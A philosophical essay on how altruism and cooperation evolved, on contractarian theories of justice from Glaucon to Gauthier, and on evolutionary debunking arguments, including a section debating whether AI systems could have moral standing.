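Barclay also describes experiments in which he and a colleague, Pleasant, had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Between rounds, a player could sometimes help the other anonymously. Players were more willing to help a cooperative partner when the help kept the partner in the experiment than when it only raised the partner's earnings. They showed no such difference with partners who had refused to cooperate. They were also less willing to save a partner when a good replacement was available. The model predicts these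 results, but people in a laboratory might simply work out their own advantage, without any evolved concern for their partners.

### Bats, herders and the sick

When a vampire bat fails to feed, its companions face a simple form of the banker's problem, in which those who most need help may be the least able to repay it. Yet according to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, the bats in the most desperate need were the most likely to receive blood. Unlike months of nursing, however, a meal works quickly and leaves the recipient able to hunt again.

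Vampire bats live in groups of eight to twelve, which roost together in larger colonies. *Reciprocity* describes field observations in which the help bats gave correlated with the help they received, and experiments in which researchers took single bats from a captive colony, kept them without food for a day, returned them and recorded every donation. Females often feed companions they have bonded with, including non-relatives. In *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, Ripperger and Carter (2021) followed such bonds over 21 months in captivity and used proximity sensors to record which bats met while foraging. The bonds predicted the meetings, so these relationships extend beyond the roost.

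The bat evidence does not distinguish having a stake in a companion from reciprocity, because a donor that keeps its companion alive also keeps alive an animal that may feed it later. Barclay's model treats reciprocity as one source of such stakes. The distinction also depends on how reciprocity is defined. Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, argues that reciprocity seems rare among animals mainly because the meaning of the word has changed.

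Some people create mutual stakes deliberately. Maasai herders choose partners for a relationship called *osotua*, or "umbilical cord", in a process that Aktipis and colleagues compare to courtship. Each partner must give the other livestock in times of need without expecting repayment, which makes both herds more likely to survive. People can also misjudge their stakes. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that calling strangers "brother", or putting them through extreme rituals together, can produce false signs of a shared fate and may lead people to sacrifice themselves, even as suicide bombers. Concern depends on cues that can be present without a real stake, as with step-siblings who grow up together.

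There is less evidence about how foragers care for their sick. Tooby and Cosmides argue that illness, injury and failed hunts were frequent, and that the ability to attract help at such times may have mattered more than small gains from exchange in good times. They add that people who were hard to replace could risk more dangerous work, such as hunting large game. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no records of who nursed whom or for how long. Tomasello and colleagues cite observations of the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, who lend each other weapons, clear trails and carry each other's children on hunting trips. These favours are consistent with people having a stake in their partners, but they demand much less than months of nursing. A better test would be to see how foragers treat those with common skills and little hope of recovery, who should receive the least care if the argument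 from irreplaceability is right.

### Hunting together

Tomasello and colleagues' *interdependence hypothesis* explains how our ancestors might have come to need one another. About two million years ago, as the climate became cooler and drier, ground-living monkeys spread and probably competed with early humans for plant foods. Early humans may have responded by scavenging large carcasses, which took several individuals because other carnivores competed for the meat. Scavenging later gave way to hunting and gathering in small parties. Eventually people could not survive without partners, a condition the researchers call *obligate collaborative foraging*.

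The *Stag Hunt* is a model of mutual need. A hunter can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth more but takes two hunters, and each must let his hare go before he knows what the other will do, so he risks catching nothing. Unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a hunter whose partner has gone after the stag does best to join him.

The hunters still have to divide the meat, and they may have to deal with others who eat without helping. Tomasello and colleagues think partner choice largely solved both problems. People avoided anyone who hogged the food or shirked the work, so fair and competent partners found more people to hunt with and left more descendants.

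The hypothesis needs both partner choice and mutual need, but partner choice tends to weaken mutual need. In Barclay's model, a hunter who can easily replace his partner has less reason to keep her alive. Barclay also found that partner choice reduces the help people give in private, though it usually increases the help they give in front of others. Choice and mutual need can still go together if people choose freely at first and then come to depend on those they chose, as *osotua* partners do.

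Much of the evidence comes from comparisons of children with chimpanzees, many of them run by the researchers who make this argument. In one task, two chimpanzees had to pull the ends of a rope at the same time to bring in a board with food on it. They often succeeded when each animal had its own pile of food in front of it. When the food was in a single pile in the middle, the dominant animal often took everything, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials. Pairs of three-year-old children worked together readily with either arrangement.

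In a 2011 study, Katharina Hamann, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello compared how children and chimpanzees shared rewards. Pairs obtained the rewards by working together, by working side by side on separate tasks, or without working at all. They found that three-year-olds shared more equally after working together than in either of the other conditions. Chimpanzees seldom let a partner take food, and how they had obtained it made no difference.

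The differences between conditions are more informative than the difference between species. If children had simply learned to share, they should have shared just as readily when nobody had worked. But adults might also teach children that people who work together should split the reward, and in other experiments, three-year-olds objected when someone broke a rule. The study shows that joint work and fair division go together early in life, as the hypothesis predicts, but it cannot show that selection is the reason.

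When chimpanzees had to give up a poor food to get a better one that took two of them to obtain, they went for the better food about 90 per cent of the time if a partner was present, almost always without checking what the partner was doing. Children as young as 18 months try to re-engage a partner who stops, while human-raised chimpanzees do not. Wild chimpanzees don't seem to control free riders well either. When those in the Taï Forest hunt monkeys, 83 per cent of bystanders get some of the meat, and at Gombe bystanders get more than the hunters do.

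In the hypothesis's later step, *group-mindedness*, groups grew and competed with one another, and people came to depend on members of their own group whom they hardly knew. They could recognise fellow members by how they spoke, prepared food or caught fish. Judgements about particular partners became norms for everyone, and people began to feel guilty when they broke them. Enforcing a norm is a burden each person would prefer to leave to others, but the burden becomes small when a whole group punishes together. On this account, competition between groups gave people a stake in many more individuals, though outsiders remained rivals.

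### Objections, and the case for infants

Three researchers who commented on the 2012 paper agreed that working together for mutual benefit was important, but they doubted parts of its account. Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees, pointed out that a chimpanzee who joins a monkey hunt gives up very little, since the fruit will still be there afterwards. He thinks each chimpanzee hunts for itself and happens to make the hunt easier for the others. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes doubted that the Stag Hunt fits human ancestors either. Scavengers don't have to catch the marrow in an abandoned carcass, and foragers in the dry African tropics often hunt big game alone.

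The published reply to this objection was that the Stag Hunt is a metaphor. The "hare" can be energy, safety or time for mating, and the "stag" can be a carcass that a group defends. The reply attributed solitary hunting to later weapons, such as bows, and cited whale hunters in Indonesia who do better together than by fishing alone. This answers the objection but makes the model less informative, because almost any joint activity becomes a Stag Hunt if the hare can be anything a participant gives up.

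The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepted the main hypothesis but thought that free riding was a problem from the start. Even if a party needs every member to drive a leopard from its kill, each would prefer not to stand closest. Extra members make success more reliable, but they also let individuals hang back more easily, and excluding a shirker can make an enemy. Sterelny also argued that group-mindedness came before large groups. Symbols that may have marked membership date from perhaps 75,000 years ago, but in his view cooperation with strangers became a central problem only with farming. Proponents of the hypothesis answered with estimates, based on brain size, that groups were already reaching a critical size between 400,000 and 150,000 years ago. Such estimates are indirect, and the proponents allowed that groups may have grown before they routinely came into conflict with one another.

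Hawkes's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that children are unusually eager to share attention and activities long before they can forage. She favoured the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's explanation, which begins with mothers who needed help. Other ape mothers raise their young almost alone. Human mothers with helpers could have another baby before the last one could feed itself, but each infant then had to compete for its mother's attention and win over other carers. Infants who could read adults' moods and engage their interest were more likely to survive. Hawkes thinks these helpers were originally grandmothers, which would also explain why women live so long after menopause. In 2012 Tomasello and colleagues replied that skills that matter in adulthood often begin to develop in childhood.

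Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, conceded that this reply was inadequate, because the skills appear in infancy, many years before people would use them to forage as adults. Infants smile at people from a distance at about six weeks, and at about a year they point things out, apparently just to share their interest. Ape infants do not develop these habits among their own kind. Human infants also share attention more readily with adults than with other infants, which makes sense if the skills evolved to attract carers.

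In the authors' combined account, shared childcare and collaborative foraging evolved together. Mothers with helpers could collect more food and share it with them. Skills that first helped infants win care proved useful to adults who hunted together, and skills useful to adults began to develop earlier, giving children time to practise. Foraging is still necessary to the account because, in the authors' view, charming a carer doesn't require the thinking needed to create a language or an institution. The combination explains more than either hypothesis alone, but it is harder to test, since a skill could have started at any age and spread to other ages. The authors acknowledge that supporting it with evidence is not straightforward.

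### Where interests coincide and where they conflict

Altruism can be a compromise only if the parties want different things, and Roberts's rule can be used to work out when they do. Suppose two partners each have a stake of 0.5 in the other, and one could give the other a benefit of 3. The helper gains if the cost is below 1.5. The recipient loses half of whatever the helper loses, and so gains if the cost is below 6. They disagree only when the cost is between 1.5 and 6. If their stakes rise to 1, both limits become 3 and they no longer disagree.

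Tomasello and colleagues describe two thieves who need each other. One can pick locks, the other can crack safes, and they will starve unless they work together. When the police question them separately, they do not face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither wants to go free while the other stays in prison.

Much of the help in this evidence also benefits the helper. The hunter who repairs his partner's spear and the player who anonymously keeps a cooperative partner in the game both gain by helping, so "compromise" is the wrong word for what they do. It is probably also the wrong word for what a well-fed bat does when it saves a starving companion with a small meal.

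Dividing food creates conflict, since whatever one hunter eats the other cannot. Dominant chimpanzees simply take the food. Three-year-olds who split a reward after working for it come much closer to a compromise, as do hunters who take turns standing nearest the leopard. Norms and punishment also suggest conflict, because people would not need to punish shirkers if everyone always gained by helping. Infants also compete with siblings for care, but the infants Hrdy describes have almost nothing to bargain with, so they depend on making adults care about them rather than on reaching an agreement.

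## The view that morality is a bargain among vulnerable equals

Contractarianism, one of the oldest theories of morality, holds that people owe one another restraint and fair dealing because each can be hurt by the rest and everyone gains if everyone holds back. Infants are an awkward case for this theory because they have nothing to bargain with. In the evolutionary model of interdependence, mutual need causes concern for others, whereas contractarians consider it a reason to treat others justly, which no longer applies if the need ends.

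### Glaucon's compromise and Hobbes's equals

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon describes how people are supposed to have invented justice. On this account, the best thing for anyone is to wrong others and go unpunished, and the worst is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate. People who have done wrong and suffered it find that they cannot have the best without risking the worst, so they agree not to wrong one another. Glaucon does not believe this, but he argues for it as strongly as he can because he wants Socrates to refute it.

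The agreement appeals only to people who lack the power to do better. In a note to the Perseids edition of the dialogue, the editor points out that for Glaucon no really strong man would join it. Glaucon illustrates this with a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Because nobody can retaliate against him, the shepherd has no use for the compromise, and he seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne.

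In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that nobody is as safe as that shepherd. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel threatened. Without a common power to keep them in awe, people live in constant fear of violent death, and in that condition nothing is unjust. They escape it when each gives up his right to do whatever he likes, if the others do the same. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his, since he would only make himself prey.

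Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people give up rights only in return for some good to themselves. It follows that someone with nothing to fear or gain from others has no reason to give up anything. Hobbes accepted something close to this in the case of God. He derives God's right to rule from irresistible power, and says that it does not come from having created us.

### When justice is useful

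Hume agreed that justice depends on people's situation, and in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he tested the idea by imagining different situations. He argued that if nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody now claims to own the air. People would also have no use for promises or boundary stones if they stayed as needy as they are but cared as much about everyone else as about themselves, because each would already want to help. Hume thought close families and good marriages come near to this.

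Hume then considered the opposite extremes. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it. A decent man who falls among ruffians may seize any sword he can find. Ordinary life lies between the extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can produce them, and people favour themselves and their friends but can see the advantage of fair rules. Philosophers now call these conditions the *circumstances of justice*. Hume held that justice is obligatory only because it is useful in these conditions.

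Hume's shipwreck example is a problem for the view that more vulnerability always means stronger duties, because on his account need supports justice only up to a point, and desperate need suspends it. His example of universal kindness matters more for altruism. If people loved each other enough, they would not need justice, so on this account justice makes up for a shortage of altruism.

### Armoured crabs and contracting gods

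In the best-known modern version of the thought experiment, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*) imagined that people had grown impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and could draw their food from the air. Rules against violence and theft would then lose what he called their "necessary nonarbitrary status". He considered the rules nonarbitrary because creatures built like us cannot survive together without them.

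H. L. A. Hart developed the argument in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Human beings are vulnerable, roughly equal in strength, limited in their altruism, short of resources, and limited in understanding and willpower. Given that most people want to live, each of these facts gives them a reason to have certain rules. Even the strongest person needs rules against violence, because others could attack him while he sleeps. Limited altruism makes such rules necessary, because people are sometimes inclined to harm each other, but it also makes the rules workable, because most people are not so bent on harm that they would ignore them.

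Hart also distinguished the reasons for having a moral code from its causes. He wrote that a population may develop a moral code only if its infants are fed in a certain way. The feeding would then be a cause of the code, but nobody would offer it as a reason for having one. Natural selection among creatures who needed each other is a cause in the same sense. Hart's case for the rules therefore depends only on whether we can still hurt one another, not on how our ancestors lived.

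Aristotle had made a similar remark about gods in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He said it would be absurd to picture them making contracts and returning deposits. Generosity would be just as odd, he thought, since they would have nobody to give to.

The crabs and the gods give the bargain theory little support, because nobody in either case can be killed. A rule against killing would have no use there, whether killing is wrong because it breaks a bargain or because of what it does to the victim. To tell these explanations apart, we need a case in which one party can be killed and the other cannot. Hart wrote that if people lost their vulnerability to each other, "one obvious reason" for the rule against killing would vanish, which leaves room for other reasons.

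### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) presents the most developed contractarian theory. Gauthier starts with people who take no interest in each other's welfare and asks what limits on self-interest they would rationally accept.

Suppose one person could make 4 alone, another could make 1, and together they could make 11, which is 6 more than they would make separately. Since neither will take less than he could make alone, the first can claim at most 10 and the second at most 7. These claims add up to more than 11, so both must concede something. Gauthier measures each concession as a share of what that person stood to gain, and picks the division in which the largest concession is as small as possible. If they can divide the proceeds freely, each gives up half of his possible gain, and they end up with 7 and 4.

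The outcome of a bargain depends heavily on each party's starting point, so Gauthier does not let anyone improve his own by first robbing his partner. He argues that people will not willingly keep a bargain that began with a robbery. Because this argument depends on the prospect of cooperation, it offers little protection to someone with whom nobody wants to cooperate.

People must also keep the bargain when they could gain by cheating. Gauthier argues that it is rational to become a conditional cooperator, who works with others of the same kind and refuses the rest, because people can partly tell who is disposed to cooperate. In the familiar case, helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient. Suppose half the population are conditional cooperators and the rest are cheats. Let p be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate when they meet,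 and q the chance that a cheat fools one of them. On average, a conditional cooperator gains p − 0.5q from an encounter and a cheat gains 1.5q, so cooperating is better if p is more than twice q. Glaucon's ring would undermine this by making cheats hard to spot, and a party strong enough to take what it wants openly would not need the ring.

### The argument in steps

These writers differ in many ways, but one argument runs through much of what they wrote:

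1. People care more about themselves and their friends than about strangers.
2. Each can be hurt by the others, and each does better if the others hold back and cooperate.
3. Nobody is strong enough to secure these benefits by force alone.
4. So each has a reason to accept limits on his conduct, if the others accept them too.
5. One party owes another a duty of justice only if both have a reason of this kind.
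6. So a party with nothing to fear or gain from another owes it no duty of justice.

Steps 1 to 4 are mostly factual and hard to deny for people living in ordinary conditions. Step 5 is a moral premise, and the conclusion depends on it. Hart's argument needs only the first four steps, because he wanted to show that any workable society must have certain rules. That claim does not imply that nothing else could justify them.

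The argument applies to some duties and leaves others alone.

| Duty | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Not to kill or injure | Each can hurt the other, and neither can safely dominate |
| To respect property | Goods are scarce, but people can produce enough if their holdings are secure |
| To keep promises and contracts | Each wants something that the other will do later |
| To divide joint gains fairly | The parties produce more together than apart |
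| To treat others gently | Neither power nor usefulness; for Hume, compassion is enough |

The last row is the one that matters most for altruism, and Hume explained it with a case of his own.

### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume imagined a species living among us that can reason but is too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. They would have to hand over anything we wanted at once, and only our kindness would hold us back. He added that this is plainly our situation with regard to animals.

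On this view, altruism doesn't depend on the bargain. We have a real duty to treat the creatures gently, and their weakness doesn't cancel it. This duty could even require more of us than justice would, since justice among equals mostly requires leaving people alone. But the creatures have no claim of their own. They cannot demand food as their right, or object if we take their land gently. This matters mainly when the strong stop being kind.

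Hume's own examples show how easily obligations of justice can stop. Europeans in the Americas, he wrote, imagined themselves as far above the inhabitants as people are above animals, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His wording suggests that they were mistaken about the difference in power. If they had been right, his account would still give us grounds to condemn the cruelty but no grounds to object to seizing the land, which seems to me the wrong verdict.

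Hume's claim that justice would be useless here also depends on whose inconvenience counts. He says that none results from our power over the creatures, but a creature that loses its food is obviously inconvenienced and would benefit greatly from a rule against taking it. If usefulness means usefulness to everyone affected, justice would be useful. Hume reaches his conclusion only by leaving out the inconvenience to those who cannot make trouble for us, and he doesn't explain why we should leave it out.

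Jean-Jacques Rousseau raised a different doubt, about whether the strong would feel any compassion at all. In *Emile* (1762), he wrote that "Man's weakness makes him sociable" and that every affection is a sign that we lack something. He could not understand how a being that needed nothing could love anything. A child, he thought, loves its nurse because it needs her and finds that she wants to help. He believed that later in life people are drawn together more by shared suffering, which creates affection, than by shared needs, which unite them only by interest.

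If Rousseau is right, a party that becomes self-sufficient loses its reasons for justice and may also lose its attachments to others. Hume's weak creatures would then be at the mercy of someone who felt nothing for them. Rousseau says that kings have no pity for their people because they never expect to be ordinary men.

But this psychological claim confuses needing someone now with having once been needy. In Rousseau's own account, Emile comes to pity others because he has suffered and can imagine their pain as his own. He does not have to need anything from them. Someone who grew up weak and later became safe would still have those memories. The claim is more plausible for a being that had never suffered, though even there Rousseau offers little beyond his inability to imagine the alternative. Hume's argument has a similar gap. He says that perfectly self-sufficient, solitary people would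 be incapable of justice, but he stipulates that each of them loves only himself, so he has already assumed their lack of concern for others.

### People who cannot reciprocate

The most common objection to the bargain theory is that it leaves out those who most need protection. Infants, people with severe lifelong disabilities, animals and future generations cannot threaten us and have little or nothing to trade. Gauthier himself accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

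In "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), Allen Buchanan argued that this view has an unbelievable result. If only contributors have claims of justice, then a person who can never contribute has no right even to be left unharmed. Buchanan thought that claims of justice can rest on features of the individual, such as needs, whatever that individual can do for others. He also argued that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. Someone with severe dyslexia may be a full partner in a farming village but shut out of an economy that runs on paperwork. Choosing the paperwork economy could be unfair to her, but a theory that gives claims only to people already inside the arrangement cannot explain why. I find this the more damaging objection, because the theory takes for granted how work is organised, which itself looks like a question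 of justice.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argued that social contract theories confuse those who make the rules with those the rules are for. Perhaps only those who can negotiate can make the rules, but they could still write rules that protect others for those others' sake. She also rejected Hume's view of what we owe animals. In her view, someone who tortures a dog not only fails in compassion but also wrongs the dog, which has a claim to better treatment.

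Contractarians reply that infants will usually grow up to be contributors and that anyone may become disabled, so self-interested people would agree to protect both groups as a kind of insurance. This argument works for accidents and old age but not for disability from birth, since adults who are bargaining already know that they weren't born disabled.

A better reply appeals to people's attachments. Parents are parties to the bargain, and they will not accept rules that leave their children unprotected. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers developed a related argument within a form of contract theory that relies less on self-interest. He argued that rules denying rights to infants or senile parents would be unstable, because people could not bring themselves to live by them, and that any attempt to draw a line among human beings would invite abuse. He thought animals were different,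 since people can easily tell them from humans and most people can live with rules that give animals no rights.

These arguments would protect nearly all human beings in practice. But they protect a child only because others care about it or because excluding it would be dangerous. Neither reason gives the child moral standing, which means being owed consideration for its own sake. An orphan whom nobody loved would be protected only as a precaution. The appeal to parents' love for their children also relies on altruism, which the bargain was supposed to do without, because Gauthier assumed the bargainers take no interest in one another.

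Gauthier responded to the problem of future generations by pointing out that generations overlap. People now alive must cooperate with younger people, who will have to cooperate with people younger still, so nobody can run down the world's resources without upsetting someone whose cooperation he needs. This answer is reasonable for soil or forests, where the damage shows early, but much weaker for harms that skip generations. If we bury waste that will leak in five hundred years, nobody we bargain with will be worse off.

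A contractarian can also say that the theory explains only justice, and that kindness governs how we treat those outside the bargain. Hume held this position, and it avoids the charge of indifference to infants and animals. But it leaves them entirely dependent on kindness, which Nussbaum argues is not enough.

### If one party stops needing the other

Invulnerability and self-sufficiency remove different reasons to bargain. A party that nobody can hurt has no reason to fear violence, but it may still want to trade, and then it has reason to keep its promises and offer decent terms. A self-sufficient party that can still be hurt gains nothing from trade but should want a truce. Only a party that is both invulnerable and self-sufficient has no reason to bargain. In Gauthier's example, if the first person could make 10 alone and the pair could still make only 11, there would be no surplus to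 divide, and he would have no reason to work with the other.

Hart thought that if some people were vastly stronger than the rest, the weak would submit on the best terms they could get and live under the "protection" of the strong. Slave-owners were individually not much stronger than their slaves, but they were organised, and Hart notes that they could be morally sensitive to each other's claims while denying slaves any protection. The bargain theory predicts this quite well, but few people would think that justifies slavery, which is a good reason to doubt step 5.

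Someone who accepts step 5 must say that the safe and self-sufficient party no longer owes the other justice. Cruelty could still be wrong, since Hume's duty of humanity never depended on the bargain. The stronger party also need not become cruel, because people often go on caring about those they no longer need.

A contractarian can therefore praise the cheque to Darfur as an act of humanity, but cannot say that the donor owes it to the children as a matter of justice. Anyone who says that has to reject step 5, as Buchanan and Nussbaum do.

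## The argument that extending an evolved norm beyond its context is arbitrary

Some contractarians think the donor owes nothing to the children in Darfur because they can do nothing for her in return. Other critics argue that because concern for others evolved among relatives, partners and members of small groups, applying it to anyone else is somewhat arbitrary.

"Arbitrary" has two meanings here. A teacher who gives extra marks to pupils whose names begin with M acts arbitrarily because no reason supports what he does. Britain's rule of driving on the left is arbitrary in a different sense, because history could easily have produced the opposite rule, but each driver still has an excellent reason to follow it. Critics who call concern for strangers arbitrary need to show that it is arbitrary in the first sense. They have argued from what the norm evolved to do, from the accidents of human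 ancestry, and from the unreliability of intuition on new problems.

### What the norm evolved to do

The argument from function has four steps:

1. Moral norms evolved because they helped individuals who lived together to cooperate and leave more descendants.
2. The point of a norm is whatever it evolved to do.
3. In some new case, applying the norm cannot do that.
4. So applying the norm in that case has no point.

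Roger Dearnaley, who describes himself as a scientist and an engineer, has defended something close to this argument about machines on internet forums. In one exchange he described morality as a compromise that reconciles the evolutionary interests of different members of a tribe. He argued that a thing that did not evolve has no such interests, so it cannot have moral standing.

Dearnaley develops the idea in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. A beaver's dam has no fitness of its own, and selection shapes dam-building for the benefit of beavers. He puts artificial intelligence in the same category as the dam. Our ancestors met intelligence only in things that had evolved, such as leopards, antelopes and other people, so we respond to an intelligent machine with feelings suited to a possible ally. He calls this a category error and compares it to trying to drink from a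 mirage. Evolved creatures look after themselves, so people can at most ally with them. But people who build a machine may be able to "align" it, by which he means making it care about human welfare instead of its own. If they give rights to very capable machines before they have managed this, he thinks, they could restrict their own ability to act and bring about human extinction.

Dearnaley's distinction does not depend on whether a being is biological. If people bred machines that evolved in the physical world, the machines would acquire interests of their own, and giving them moral weight would not be an error. He also exempts uploaded humans, people whose minds have been copied into a computer. They would still have human motives and some kind of kin, and any member of society might one day be uploaded.

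He calls his advice prudential and says he draws no normative conclusion. When he says that people "should" avoid the error, he means it as one might say the immune system should fight infection. In the comments he wrote that if people do this, everyone will die, so anyone who doesn't want that had better not do it. He also limited the advice, saying he was neutral about giving moral weight to weak systems and cautiously in favour of giving it to badly aligned systems of roughly human ability that behave socially as people do.

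Several commenters were unpersuaded. One replied that a sentient being's suffering matters regardless of evolution, and that the advice was a disguised moral prescription. The commenter also rejected the choice between moral weight and extinction, since people could store a dangerous machine, switched off, until they could look after it safely. Dearnaley had no objection to storing it. Another commenter pointed out that most people have no say in whether anyone builds such machines, so how to treat the ones that exist is a separate question. In the earlier exchange, a critic observed that if fitness were the measure of virtue, Genghis Khan would be the most virtuous man, and that people are free to admire celibate saints instead.

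### Whether a function gives anyone a reason

The second step is the weak one. Biologists use "function" in a technical sense, which *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen 2014) illustrates with black-headed gulls. The gulls clear empty eggshells out of their nests. The shells' white lining attracts predators, so gulls that removed them had more surviving chicks, which makes protecting chicks the function of the behaviour. This is a fact about which gulls left descendants, and it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to want more gulls. The function of human concern is likewise a fact about which humans left descendants.

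Whether Dearnaley's mirage analogy fills the gap depends on what the person wants. A traveller who walks towards a mirage fails by her own standard, because she wants water and there is none. Someone who comforts a doll to stop it suffering makes a similar mistake. But if a machine could suffer, a person who set out to relieve its suffering and succeeded would have done what she wanted, however the machine came to exist. One commenter asked Dearnaley about an emulated human mind that had never had a body. Such a mind might feel everything that an uploaded person feels, and it is hard to see why only the uploaded person's pain should count. The donor to Darfur also achieves her aim, because she wants the children to eat and her money buys food.

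Dearnaley also argues that a well-aligned machine would refuse moral weight. He compares such a machine to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants diners to eat it and tells them so. If a being wanted nothing for itself, people might well owe it less. But this reason depends on the being's wishes, so it would apply equally to an evolved creature with the same wishes, however unlikely such a creature is.

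The argument from function also proves too much. Parental care and sex evolved because they helped our ancestors to pass on their genes, so by step 2 it would be pointless to care for an unrelated adopted child or to have sex with contraception. Dearnaley can avoid part of this, since an adopted child evolved and belongs to the society whose members' interests morality reconciles. But he also objects to concern for machines as maladaptive, and by that standard adoption and contraception are often mistakes too. Friendship with non-relatives is a less convincing counterexample, because it probably benefited our ancestors through returned favours and the stake friends have in each other's survival. Sitting with a dying friend is a harder case for the argument, because the friend will never help anybody again, yet few people would conclude that the visit is pointless.

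A defender could reply that fitness is the right standard, but it is hard to say what would support this. If the reason is that selection shaped us to serve fitness, the defender has assumed that we should do what selection shaped us to do, which is the claim in dispute. If the reason is that people care about having descendants, then the real standard is what people care about, and many people care about strangers. So the choice of fitness is also arbitrary, in the sense that no reason supports it.

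Dearnaley's practical advice has better support than the argument from function, because it relies on something almost everyone does want, the survival of humanity. But then the danger justifies the caution, and the claim about categories adds little. As one of his critics pointed out, a human could pose the same risks. People would restrain a sufficiently dangerous person without concluding that his suffering did not matter.

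People do have a reason to drop a norm that has lost its function if they kept it for the sake of that function, as with the wartime blackout. The donor doesn't send money in order to have more descendants, so she loses no reason to send it when she learns that it won't have that effect.

### The whale's tail and the hive-bee

Whales swim by beating their tails up and down, while fish beat theirs from side to side. The horizontal tail gives whales no special advantage in the sea. Mogensen explains that whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, and selection adapted the spine they already had. Ancestry alone explains why the tail is horizontal, although selection made it good for swimming. He thinks human morality reflects accidents of ancestry in much the same way.

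Charles Darwin had suggested as much in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if it became about as intelligent as a human being, though not necessarily the same conscience as ours. If people grew up under the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Reviewers were appalled. One complained in *The Edinburgh Review* that Darwin had reduced the sense of right and wrong to the outcome of "a series of accidents", and predicted the ruin of society if the doctrine became popular. Frances Cobbe wrote in *The Theological Review* that Darwin's theory would make conscience a mere "provincial prejudice".

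Their worry can be set out as an argument:

1. We have our moral intuitions partly because we descend from a particular line of social apes.
2. Equally intelligent creatures with different ancestors could have had conflicting intuitions.
3. We have no independent reason to think that our ancestry brought us closer to the moral truth than theirs would have brought them.
4. So our intuitions, by themselves, do not justify our moral beliefs.

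Mogensen connects this with a more familiar unease he calls *contingency anxiety*, which people feel when they discover that they hold a belief because of who their parents were or where they grew up. He argues that whether the discovery should weaken the belief depends on how much weight we ought to give to those who disagree with us. In his view, nobody may give an intuition special status just because it is their own. Darwin's bees then count as imaginary opponents, and if all we can say for our side is that it is ours, we should become less confident.

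At most, a norm's evolutionary origin could remove support for it. Mogensen distinguishes evidence that a belief is false from evidence that its grounds are untrustworthy. A scientist who learns that someone doctored her data loses her reason to believe the hypothesis but gains no reason to think it false. Similarly, if the evolutionary origin of the donor's intuition that she should help discredits it, she still has no evidence that she shouldn't.

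Darwin's example is also weaker than it looks, because his bees differ from us in circumstances as well as instincts. If a hive could survive only by killing its males, a bee and a human might agree that individuals should do what their community needs, and disagree only about what that is. Step 2 requires creatures who know all the facts we know and still see nothing good in relieving suffering. Such creatures may be possible, but the hive-bees don't show that they are.

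A more basic difficulty with using this argument against helping strangers is that it applies to every part of morality that ancestry has influenced. If our descent from apes discredits concern for a child in Darfur, it also discredits concern for a brother, which Darwin's bees lack too. Caring more about insiders than outsiders is as much a product of our ancestry as caring about anyone at all. The argument might support giving up both kinds of concern, but not just one.

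### Street's dilemma and what debunking assumes

The philosopher Sharon Street published a related argument in 2006, which she called a Darwinian dilemma. It concerns selection more than accidents of ancestry, and it would apply even if every intelligent species were bound to evolve the same values, since they might all be wrong. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) presents it as a problem for objectivists, who think some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes.

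Street begins from the claim that selection has heavily influenced what people value. Creatures that value their lives tend to leave more descendants than creatures that cherish death. An objectivist could say that selection led our ancestors towards the true values. Street considers this poor science, because the effects of these attitudes on reproduction explain them whether or not they are true. The objectivist's only alternative is to say that selection had no connection with the true values, in which case most of our values are probably mistaken.

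Street concludes that objectivism is false, not that people should give up their values. Richard Joyce, who developed a similar argument independently, concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified, but he allows that people might keep morality as a useful fiction. Neither conclusion implies that people should stop helping strangers. Mogensen rejects Street's argument. He thinks an objectivist can accept that evolved beliefs turned out to be true by coincidence, and defends this by comparing it to the debate in cosmology over why the universe seems finely tuned for life.

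Kahane's analysis is useful because it makes explicit what any debunking argument of this kind needs:

1. Evolution explains why we hold a certain belief about value.
2. Evolution does not track the truth about value.
3. There is a truth about value, independent of our attitudes, for a belief to track.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

On the second premise, evolution is like the hypnotist, who can plant a belief whether or not it is true.

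The first premise is harder to establish than it appears, because every belief has causes unrelated to its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to relativity. To debunk a belief, an evolutionary explanation has to rule out good reasons for holding it. On FitzPatrick's realist view it doesn't, since the donor may be right that the children's hunger is a good reason to help. Kahane also thinks it very implausible that evolution straightforwardly explains all our values, since they differ so much between and within cultures. Where its influence is only partial and we can roughly estimate it, he thinks we should lower our confidence in proportion.

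The third premise limits whom the argument applies to. If values ultimately come from what people care about, there is no independent truth that selection could have failed to track, and people can accept the whole evolutionary history without giving up their concerns. Kahane notes that, oddly, a person could then be rationally required to change her views about right and wrong merely because she had changed her theory of what values are.

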